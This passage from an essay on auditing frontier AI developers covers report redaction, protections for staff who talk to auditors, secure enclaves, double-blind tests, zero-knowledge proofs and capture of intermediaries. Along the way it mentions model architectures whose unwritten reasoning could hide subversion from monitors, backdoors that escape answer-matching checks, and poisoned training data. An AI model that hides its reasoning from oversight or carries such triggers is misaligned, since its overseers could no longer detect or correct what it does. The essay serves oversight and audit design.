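Using the developer's own staff as the intermediary therefore protects its secrets from outsiders best, but it is the worst arrangement for the auditor's tests and gives the intermediary the most opportunity to select records. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks under the other arrangements without insisting on a single body. Hurel and colleagues recommend that they limit each auditor to the records needed for the claim she is checking, set her login to expire automatically and require her to destroy her copies afterwards.

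### What redaction does to a finding

Secrets can leak through the auditor's published report as well as during the audit, but redacting the report can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. One example is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reader who suspects that a shortage of computing power will slow progress can see that METR disagrees but can't check its reasons.

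Anthropic's concern that the redacted details could help other developers go faster is serious, because that would increase the risk METR was studying. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers who see only the conclusion therefore can't tell how much of it depends on METR's judgement. The redactions would matter less if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because most competent readers would then have drawn the same conclusion from it.

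### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Citing two people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported on 13 October that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. According to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

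Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. Two days later, it set out three tiers of access, as CNA reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. Those in the upper two don't, but their reports are subject to redactions, which they may challenge in public. Anthropic's reply was therefore accurate about METR, which is in the top tier. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio started in the lowest, so auditors may have the least control over their first report on a company.

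OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It told Reuters that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Nine days later, METR and Redwood published their summary of the summer pilot under terms that, as Reuters reported, did not let them disclose redactions independently. OpenAI may have been describing its practice for future work, but its description did not fit the pilot.

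Reuters had also seen a contract that barred a model evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business. Their effect in an audit depends on who decides what is confidential.

A developer can also influence a report without redacting it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they also said they had worried that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. Rules about redaction don't help readers see what an auditor decided not to write.

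### Comparing the remedies

Before the audit, the auditor and developer can agree on which categories of secrets the developer may remove. Anthropic has put customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits to METR. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for a developer to claim, after reading a bad finding, that the finding is a trade secret. But a category can cover information the auditor needs. Some new architectures might let models reason at length without writing the steps down, which would weaken one of the main ways of detecting subversion. An auditor who can't see the architecture would struggle to check a claim that reasoning behind subversion is detectable. The auditor should ask for an exception to learn whether a design allows this unwritten reasoning, without learning how the design works.

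**A public count of redactions** is easy to produce, and the auditor can make it hard to fake. If the developer hashes each field of a record separately when it commits to its data, it can withhold a user's name and still prove that the rest is unchanged, and the auditor can count the withheld fields. But a single redaction that removes the decisive experiment matters more than fifty that remove only names. A count of zero can also mislead. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, stated that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but had redacted nothing, and that no conclusion had changed during Anthropic's review. This is a model of clear disclosure, but the three had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so there was less to redact than in METR's later assessment.

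Readers learn more when an auditor may say which conclusions depend on withheld evidence than when she may only say how many items were withheld. In its assessment of Anthropic's research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers also can't catch an auditor's own mistakes this way, because they learn that the evidence exists but not whether she understood it.

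A trusted reader who sees the unredacted report and comments on it publicly can catch mistakes, and can also catch a public version that gives the wrong impression. For example, METR read both a public and a private version for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's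 early warning threshold.

That difference could arise without anyone lying. "Less than two" was a fair reading of a central estimate just below two, but it gave the public little idea of how close the threshold was. Neither a count of redactions nor a list of secrets would have revealed the problem. Of the four remedies, only the trusted reader has a second person examine the evidence itself, so it is the one to insist on when a major decision depends on the finding. The reader should not be the auditor who wrote the report, and the developer should not be able to veto what the reader says about it. For a routine audit, agreed categories and the right to explain redactions may be enough.

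### Employees who talk to auditors

An employee can tell an auditor about a record that the developer never supplied or redacted. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute over contact with outsiders. The two sides disagree about why.

A month earlier, the news site The Information had claimed that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected the three of passing model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni said investigators identified the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal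 phones, and found that some of them had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically.

OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also said that its investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described publicly, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published the details. It had reason to worry about spying, since the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a person accused of bugging its meeting rooms, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers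 Over Signal Chats*.

The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said he had permission to discuss a proposal on model designs with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove her access to it nearly a year before. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not a problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

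Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The messages were deleted, so no one can use them to show whether the people who sent them leaked anything.

The dismissals matter to auditors either way, because what employees will say depends on what they think might happen to them. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang worried that they would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have a stake in the dispute, so their word is limited evidence of how widespread the fear is, but even a little fear can make interviews much less informative. Suppose five employees know of a serious problem and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The chance that all five stay silent is

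0.5^5 ≈ 3%

If fear cuts each employee's chance to 10%, it becomes

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Five interviews that reveal no problem are good evidence that there isn't one in the first case, but weak evidence in the second. The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the five people's decisions about whether to speak up as independent, when one frightening event can silence them all.

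Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. A public letter from evaluators, which more than 200 researchers had signed by then, called for protection from retaliation. An auditor can ask for all of this in her contract, including a named channel that staff may use without a manager reading their messages. She should also ask for a written promise not to punish anyone for using the channel, and find out whether her interviewees have seen that promise. If the company refuses, she can still interview staff, but she should give little weight to anyone's silence.

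## Running tests on data the auditor never sees

An auditor can sometimes check records without reading them. Suppose the coding agent's 20,000 transcripts contain customers' private code, and the developer refuses to show them to outsiders. The auditor can write a program that counts rule violations, send it to the evaluation team to run, and get back the count.

The auditor writes the program using mock data, which are invented records in the same format as the real ones. She can use them to find ordinary bugs, such as a crash when a transcript contains no tool use. But if the agent often breaks the rule in a way that nobody included in the mock data, her program may count those runs as clean. She should therefore have it return the number of transcripts it couldn't classify as well as the number of violations.

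The auditor still has to trust the team, which could alter her program, run it on only some of the transcripts, or make up the result. Including cases with known answers offers some protection. Suppose she writes 20 transcripts, flips a coin to decide whether each one contains a violation, and asks for a score for every transcript. Someone guessing would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. But the team knows which transcripts came from her, so it could run her program on those 20 and invent the other 20,000 scores. Known cases work well only if the people running the program can't identify them.

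The auditor's program could copy out the developer's records, so the developer's staff will want to read the code before running it. Even a program that returns only counts can reveal information about individual transcripts. If the auditor asks for the number of violations in all 20,000 transcripts and then in all but one, the difference is the number in the omitted transcript. To prevent this, the developer can limit the auditor's queries or add random noise to the answers. Noise of about five either way makes little difference to a count of 100 but makes a count of 3 useless, so it hinders audits of rare failures the most.

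### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave lets the auditor rely on a chip and a known piece of software instead of the evaluation team. Trask and colleagues describe the process in detail:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
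2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software can't read this key, even if it belongs to the cloud provider. A technician who copied the memory would get scrambled data.
3. As the enclave loads its software, each layer hashes the next before handing over control. Together these hashes form the measurement, a fingerprint of the software from the firmware up to the application.
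4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, a number the auditor has just chosen and a public key created inside the enclave. This report is the hardware attestation. Her number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
5. The auditor compares the measurement with the one she expects. To know what to expect, she needs a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and so an identical hash. Without one, she can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does.
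6. If everything matches, she encrypts her tests with the enclave's public key and sends them. The developer makes the same checks before it sends the model.

She doesn't have to compile the software herself, because one honest person who compiles it and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. But she can't check the lowest layers, because Intel and AMD keep their processors' internal code secret. Trask and colleagues consider this risk limited, since every customer gets the same code and a cloud operator can't change it to target one customer.

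Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, as *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) also notes. An approved program could still have a flaw that lets an administrator log in and change the results. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in an enclave system built for WhatsApp. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have added a setting that made the enclave load hostile code without changing the measurement. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything the enclave reads that the measurement doesn't cover.

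### The double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders test a commercial model in an enclave. The tests were meant to keep the model secret from the evaluators and the prompts secret from Google.

Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered hazards such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The nonprofit OpenMined provided PySyft, software for exchanging and approving code.

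For the AVERI test, the partners used one machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts memory and a single NVIDIA H100 graphics chip (GPU). In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, either side can start the enclave, and the side that does gains only one special power, which is to switch it off. Both sides check the attestation, then upload their code and secret material. They may hide parts of their code from each other if software in the enclave confirms that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. After both sides approve the test, the enclave runs it and releases the results to the recipients they agreed on.

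The general design returns only summary scores to the evaluator, but in the pilot AVERI decrypted the model's outputs and its staff graded them, so they could read disputed answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Trask and colleagues published no score, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini's safety.

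They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from measurements in the pilot. In their experience, legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than the hardware. The pilot was a clear advance on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. But Google risked much less than it would have with its newest model. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the pilot's model to June 2025, 14 months before the announcement.

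The pilot fell short of the ideal procedure in three ways. Google found it too difficult to rebuild the model using only open-source components, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the uninspected code used only approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build used private signing keys. Most seriously, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google was part of the verification path, as Trask and colleagues admit.

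An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not working together against the user. In this case, Google was the cloud provider, the developer under test, and the company from which AVERI wanted to hide its prompts. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but under the override test in AS 2310, an auditor would have to look for another way to confirm the attestation.

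One option is to use the chip manufacturer's own attestation service. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, reviewed Google's enclave product on Intel processors and found no major vulnerabilities in its design or implementation. But the version it reviewed used Intel's attestation service, so the finding doesn't settle the concern about Google's. An auditor negotiating a similar test should ask for Intel's service or for a cloud provider that doesn't own the model.

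### Examining the model's internals

An auditor who receives only answers can't run probes on a model's internal activity. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, would put the tools for this inside the enclave. A standard interface would give the auditor signals about the model's internal activity without revealing its weights, and output controls would limit how much information could leave the enclave. This arrangement resembles the "de facto" white-box access that Tlaie and Farrell described.

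The exit is necessary because internal activity can reveal the weights. In its simplest form, a layer of a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a grid of weights *W*:

y = Wx

If the layer takes 4,096 numbers as input, an auditor who exports *x* and *y* for 4,096 suitably different inputs can solve for every weight in the grid. The exit might therefore release only a probe's final score for each transcript, which would protect the weights but make it hard for her to tell why a probe failed.

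The proposal describes confidential computing, the technology behind enclaves, as ready for production, but the interface as still needing to be built and tested. Calling confidential computing ready seems optimistic for the largest models. The Gemini pilot ran on one GPU, and Trask and colleagues say that models with trillions of parameters will need clusters of protected machines, which they have not yet tried.

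### Tying the test to the deployed model

The double-blind procedure ends when the parties shut down the enclave, so it doesn't show that the public gets the model that passed. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system that also covers deployment. One enclave runs the audit and publishes a signed record linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. A second enclave then serves the model to users, but only if the model's hash matches the one in the record. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audited model and its score, so a user who receives a harmful answer can prove to a regulator that it came from a model that had passed.

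The Cambridge team tested the idea with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small public model, on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They had to compress the model to fit it into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the enclave with an ordinary processor (CPU) and with the uncompressed model on a GPU.

| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
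| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that running benchmarks in the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as using a GPU, but their prices suggest that this figure covers only the move from a GPU to an ordinary CPU. The enclave more than doubles the cost again, to about 48 times the GPU price. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to cut the overhead to as little as five times, still far above the 5% that Trask and colleagues cite from NVIDIA. Neither team measured the overhead of protected GPUs, so an auditor should ask for a trial run before agreeing to a budget.

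Compression also makes the audit results weaker evidence about the deployed model. The system can prove that the audited version is a compressed copy of the full one, but compression may change the model's behaviour. The enclave version scored 7.5 percentage points lower on general knowledge, partly because the two set-ups could handle different amounts of text. To check a claim about a refusal rate, an auditor would want to test at least a sample of prompts on both versions.

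### Testing a model's identity from its answers

Most public models don't provide a signed statement with each answer. An auditor can still compare a public model with the one she tested by asking both the same questions many times. Suppose the tested model picks the first of two equally good answers in 60% of 400 attempts, and the public model picks it in 50% of 400. If the models were the same, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 comparisons. To detect a gap of two percentage points equally reliably, she would need about 10,000 attempts for each model.

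The auditor should send the questions through ordinary accounts and disguise them as normal use. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could recognise them and send them to the audited model while giving everyone else a different one. She also needs to match the settings. If the answers still clearly differ, she should ask the developer what changed, because the cause could be a new filter she doesn't know about rather than a swapped model.

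Matching answers don't prove that two models are the same, because the models could answer thousands of harmless questions alike and still behave differently on the rare request that triggers a backdoor. Matching hashes show that the weights are identical, but differing hashes don't show how much the weights changed. If the developer updates its model every week, the auditor can use hashes to learn when a new version appeared and repeated questions to judge whether it needs a new audit. She should include some of her safety tests among those questions, since their results bear directly on the developer's claim.

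### Proving a score without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require trusting a chip manufacturer. Suppose a developer has published a commitment to its model's weights and claims that the model refuses 990 of 1,000 requests. Without revealing the weights, the developer could prove that it knows weights matching the commitment, and that a model with those weights gives answers to these requests that a specific grader counts as 990 refusals.

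To construct the proof, the developer writes out each step of the computation as numbers in a huge grid, with equations that link the cells. For example, a step that picks the larger of two numbers, c = max(a, b), becomes

(c − a)(c − b) = 0, with c − a ≥ 0 and c − b ≥ 0

The first equation makes *c* equal to one of the two numbers, and the other conditions make it the larger one. If the developer falsified any step, at least one equation would fail. Checking every equation would take too long and would expose the weights, so the proof combines them into an equation between two polynomials and tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points, which gives

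chance that a false equation passes ≤ d / number of possible points

If the degree is one million and there are 10^76 possible points, this chance is at most 10^−70. The developer must commit to the grid before learning which point the test will use. Random numbers mixed into the grid keep the weights hidden.

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a full audit system, ZKAudit, on this principle. In the first stage, the developer publishes commitments to its training data and final weights, along with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. In the second stage, an outsider can request any calculation on the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. Earlier researchers had proved that individual neural network outputs were computed correctly, but ZKAudit made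 it practical to prove the training of some modern networks.

They tried the system on image classifiers and a small film recommender:

| Audit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does the recommender suppress a given film? (ranking accurate to within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same question, accurate to within 1 point | $10.59 |
| Does a training set of 1,020 images contain anything close to a copyrighted work? | $108 |
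| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The copyright audit could be adapted to check that the model was not trained on the test questions, a claim for which auditors usually have to accept a signed statement. The developer would prove that no item in its training data closely resembled a test question. This would work only if the measure of resemblance caught reworded questions. The developer would also learn the questions unless the proof hid them too. In general, a zero-knowledge proof of this kind protects the developer's secrets but not the auditor's, because the developer runs the computation.

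ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic refused to show even to METR. It does not protect against poisoned data, which is training examples planted to make the model misbehave, because the proof would still correctly show that training on those examples produced the weights.

The main obstacle is the computation needed to produce proofs for large models. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on a single image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, even though the model, MobileNet v2, is small enough to run on a phone. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. A developer could therefore prove a small safety filter's score long before it could prove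 its flagship model's score.

Auditors can reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only some answers. Suppose the developer commits to all 1,000 answers before the auditor picks 100 at random for proof, which takes a tenth of the computation of proving them all. If the developer had turned 40 failures into refusals, the sample would include at least one altered answer about 99% of the time. If it had altered only four, the chance would fall to about 34%.

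*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits when the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence that others can check later. It recommends sampling for continuous, high-volume checks, and enclaves when everyone is willing to trust the hardware. For today's largest models, the auditor has little choice but to trust some hardware or do without these methods.

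### Hidden runs and weak tests

Enclaves and proofs both show that a particular computation gave a particular result, but not how many other computations the developer tried first. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best result. In a safety audit, this tactic could work by luck alone. A model with a 5% failure rate has about an 11% chance of passing the refusal test on 100 random transcripts, but about a 96% chance of passing at least once in 27 attempts.

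A developer could test several versions of a model and report only the best result, which could still come with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the auditor should fix the model's hash before testing and publish the result of every attempt. Keeping the prompts private also helps, because it makes it harder for the developer to tune the model to the test.

The party that hosts the enclave could still switch it off if a run seemed to be going badly. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave publishes one record when it starts and another when it has a result, so a missing second record would reveal an interrupted run. But the first record doesn't identify the model, because the developer hasn't loaded it yet. An auditor could ask the developer to commit to a model version before the enclave starts and to explain any interruption in writing.

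Running a weak test inside an enclave does not make it stronger. One benchmark in the Cambridge study was ToxicChat, in which 1.78% of prompts are jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards). If the 500 prompts in the study contained the same share, only about nine were jailbreaks. A signed record that 2.4% of answers were toxic would then be poor evidence of how the model handles an attacker. The auditor should examine the prompts and the grader before accepting the record.

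### When the hardware fails

Schnabl and colleagues list several known attacks on enclaves. Some infer secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory, some interrupt the processor at chosen moments, and others make two memory addresses refer to the same place. Whoever controls the machine is well placed to try these attacks. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, argues that the useful assurance a cloud provider can add is that the enclave is in a guarded data centre, not an attacker's laboratory. The auditor can rely on this assurance only if the guards don't work for the developer.

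Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws, and an auditor can refuse to use a machine whose attestation shows an outdated version. But if researchers discover a flaw next year, there may be no way to tell whether the developer exploited it in an audit this year. The auditor should record the exact hardware and software versions so that she can at least identify which of her verdicts are in doubt.

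The auditor could also run the same test on chips from two manufacturers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. Suppose each manufacturer's enclave has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker would have to break both to forge matching results, and the chance of that is 0.25%. But breaking either one would be enough to steal the model or the prompts, and the chance of that is almost 10%. Using two types of enclave therefore makes sense when a false verdict would do more harm than a leak.

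### Information barriers in nuclear inspections

Arms inspectors have a similar problem. They can measure radiation to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Their solution is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers from the 1990s, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype together.

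Both the host country and the inspectors have to trust the device. The host country worries that it might store or transmit the measurement, while the inspectors worry about a hidden switch that makes the light turn green for an empty container. Either side would have good reason to object if the other built the device alone, so designers keep the electronics simple and let both sides examine the plans.

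Random selection gives the inspectors further protection. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. The host keeps the one they used, since it may contain secrets. If the host has tampered with one device, the inspectors have a 10% chance of choosing it for the measurement. If the host has tampered with two or more, at least one will end up in the inspectors' laboratory, where they have a chance of finding the tampering.

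An AI auditor can't take apart a modern chip and check its billions of transistors, but she can choose at random, at the last minute, which of a cloud provider's machines will run the test. She can also have independent experts rebuild the software. Inspectors also check their device on objects that should turn the light red, and the auditor can similarly load a model with a known fault into the enclave and confirm that it fails. If the people running the enclave can't tell which model she has loaded, they can't rig the test to pass the developer's model and fail the faulty one.

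## Keeping the intermediary independent

The developer usually chooses the intermediary that runs the enclave, holds the records or writes the report that everyone else reads. If that intermediary comes to serve the developer's interests, the auditor can follow every step correctly and still pass a false claim. This problem, called capture, can arise without a bribe or even a conscious decision.

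### Five routes to capture

An intermediary that the developer appoints and pays has a reason to please the developer, who can give the next contract to someone else. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small organisations, which puts them at risk of depending on the companies they assess. They also cite research on financial auditing, where such incentives push findings in management's favour.

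Charitable funding reduces this pressure but doesn't remove every tie to AI companies. METR relies on donations and takes no pay for its evaluations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that AI companies have given METR access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds that some billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support evaluators. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

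Bak-Coleman documents ties but does not identify a distorted report. He argues that independence depends partly on whether a reasonable outsider would believe in it, and a regulator who must defend relying on a report would probably agree. Still, she should worry less about a donor who has no say over the findings than about a contract the developer can cancel.

Other business with the developer can threaten independence more than the audit fee does. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

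Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood felt a version of this pressure, and their worry about deterring developers influenced their Hugging Face report.

Staff also move between evaluators and developers. AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation is simultaneously working for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, 2026) objects that this question doesn't cover recent jobs, finished consulting work or pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. During METR's assessment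 of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the answer to the AEF-1 question was no. METR disclosed the talks, as Bak-Coleman notes, so readers could take them into account, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with a prospective employer.

Finally, an intermediary can lose its independence by relying on the developer to explain the data. An outsider who opens an unfamiliar log has to ask the developer's staff what a field means or why 150 runs are missing. After a few weeks of reasonable answers, she may start to share the developer's view of which oddities deserve attention. A conflict-of-interest form won't reveal this, because she has nothing to declare.

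### Accenture's business with Anthropic

An insurer that can't send its own staff into Anthropic may have to rely on Faculty, the Accenture business that will lead the embedded evaluation there. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for this work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

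The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on evaluators' independence, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), came out on the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. It says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, that they should have no "other significant commercial business" with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, but none of the accounts of the deal suggests that it fails the other two.

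Unlike Andersen, Accenture is a customer of the company it will evaluate, and a large customer can complain at little risk to itself. But Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and a report that Claude is unsafe could make some of those projects harder to sell.

Anthropic has been open about part of the problem. It says it is funding the work itself because the work is important and urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It also presents Accenture's knowledge of how companies use AI as an advantage. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can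 trust what they report".

These answers deal better with the question of who pays than with the objection about other business. If a pooled fund paid Accenture, the joint business group would still exist. Some of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations, which would face less competition if its conditions ruled out large consultancies. But their condition on other business resembles American law, which since the Enron scandal has barred financial auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

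None of this shows that Faculty will soften its findings. An insurer can still use Faculty's reports, as long as it allows for the chance of capture when deciding how much weight to give a favourable one.

### How capture limits confidence

Return to the auditor who starts out 70% confident in a claim and whose audit passes a true claim 95% of the time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that her intermediary is captured and passes false claims just as readily as true ones. Suppose also that her tests are perfect when the intermediary is honest, so that no false claim gets through. A false claim then passes only through capture, which happens 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% of the time. After a pass, her confidence is

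(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.19) = 0.665 / 0.722 ≈ 92%

She might hope to do better by running more tests, but a captured intermediary can doctor the tenth set of records as easily as the first. If it treats true and false claims alike, the pass rates cancel out and leave

limit = 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × chance that capture hides a false claim)

The limit in this formula doesn't depend on the number of tests. It can be raised only by starting with better evidence for the claim or by making capture less likely to hide a false claim. Adding a second intermediary can make that less likely because, with perfect tests, a false claim then goes undetected only if both intermediaries are captured.

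| Evidence behind the pass | Chance that capture hides a false claim | Highest confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| One perfect test through one intermediary | 20% | 92% |
| Ten perfect tests through the same intermediary | 20% | 92% |
| Perfect tests through two intermediaries, where capture of one gives a 50% chance of capture of the other | 10% | 96% |
| Perfect tests through two independent intermediaries | 4% | 98% |

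The second channel doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the auditor reruns the test herself, and her rerun passes 95% of true claims but also 30% of false ones. If the claim passes both the intermediary's audit and her rerun, her confidence in it reaches about 97%, which is more than any number of perfect tests through the first channel could give her. But the rerun has to be independent of the intermediary, because a captured intermediary that also supplies the model for her rerun could give her a safer version.

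The 20% is invented, and nobody can measure the real value precisely. With a single intermediary, the limit is 98% if the auditor thinks 5% is more realistic, and 82% if she fears 50%. She can at least write down her estimate and her reasons, using the five routes as a checklist.

A captured intermediary has no motive to invent failures, so the risk of capture undermines a pass more than a fail. In the example with one intermediary, a fail would lower the auditor's confidence from 70% to about 13%. An assessor could have a motive to invent failures if a competitor of the developer has a stake in it. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. He doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements don't show whether it still holds the stake.

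An intermediary's record of publishing bad news about a developer is also evidence about whether the developer has captured it. Weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, METR said that the company's public risk report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating. That counts against capture, though less than a plainly unwelcome finding would, because some investors may be pleased to hear that Anthropic is improving its models faster than it had implied.

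### The Gujarat experiment

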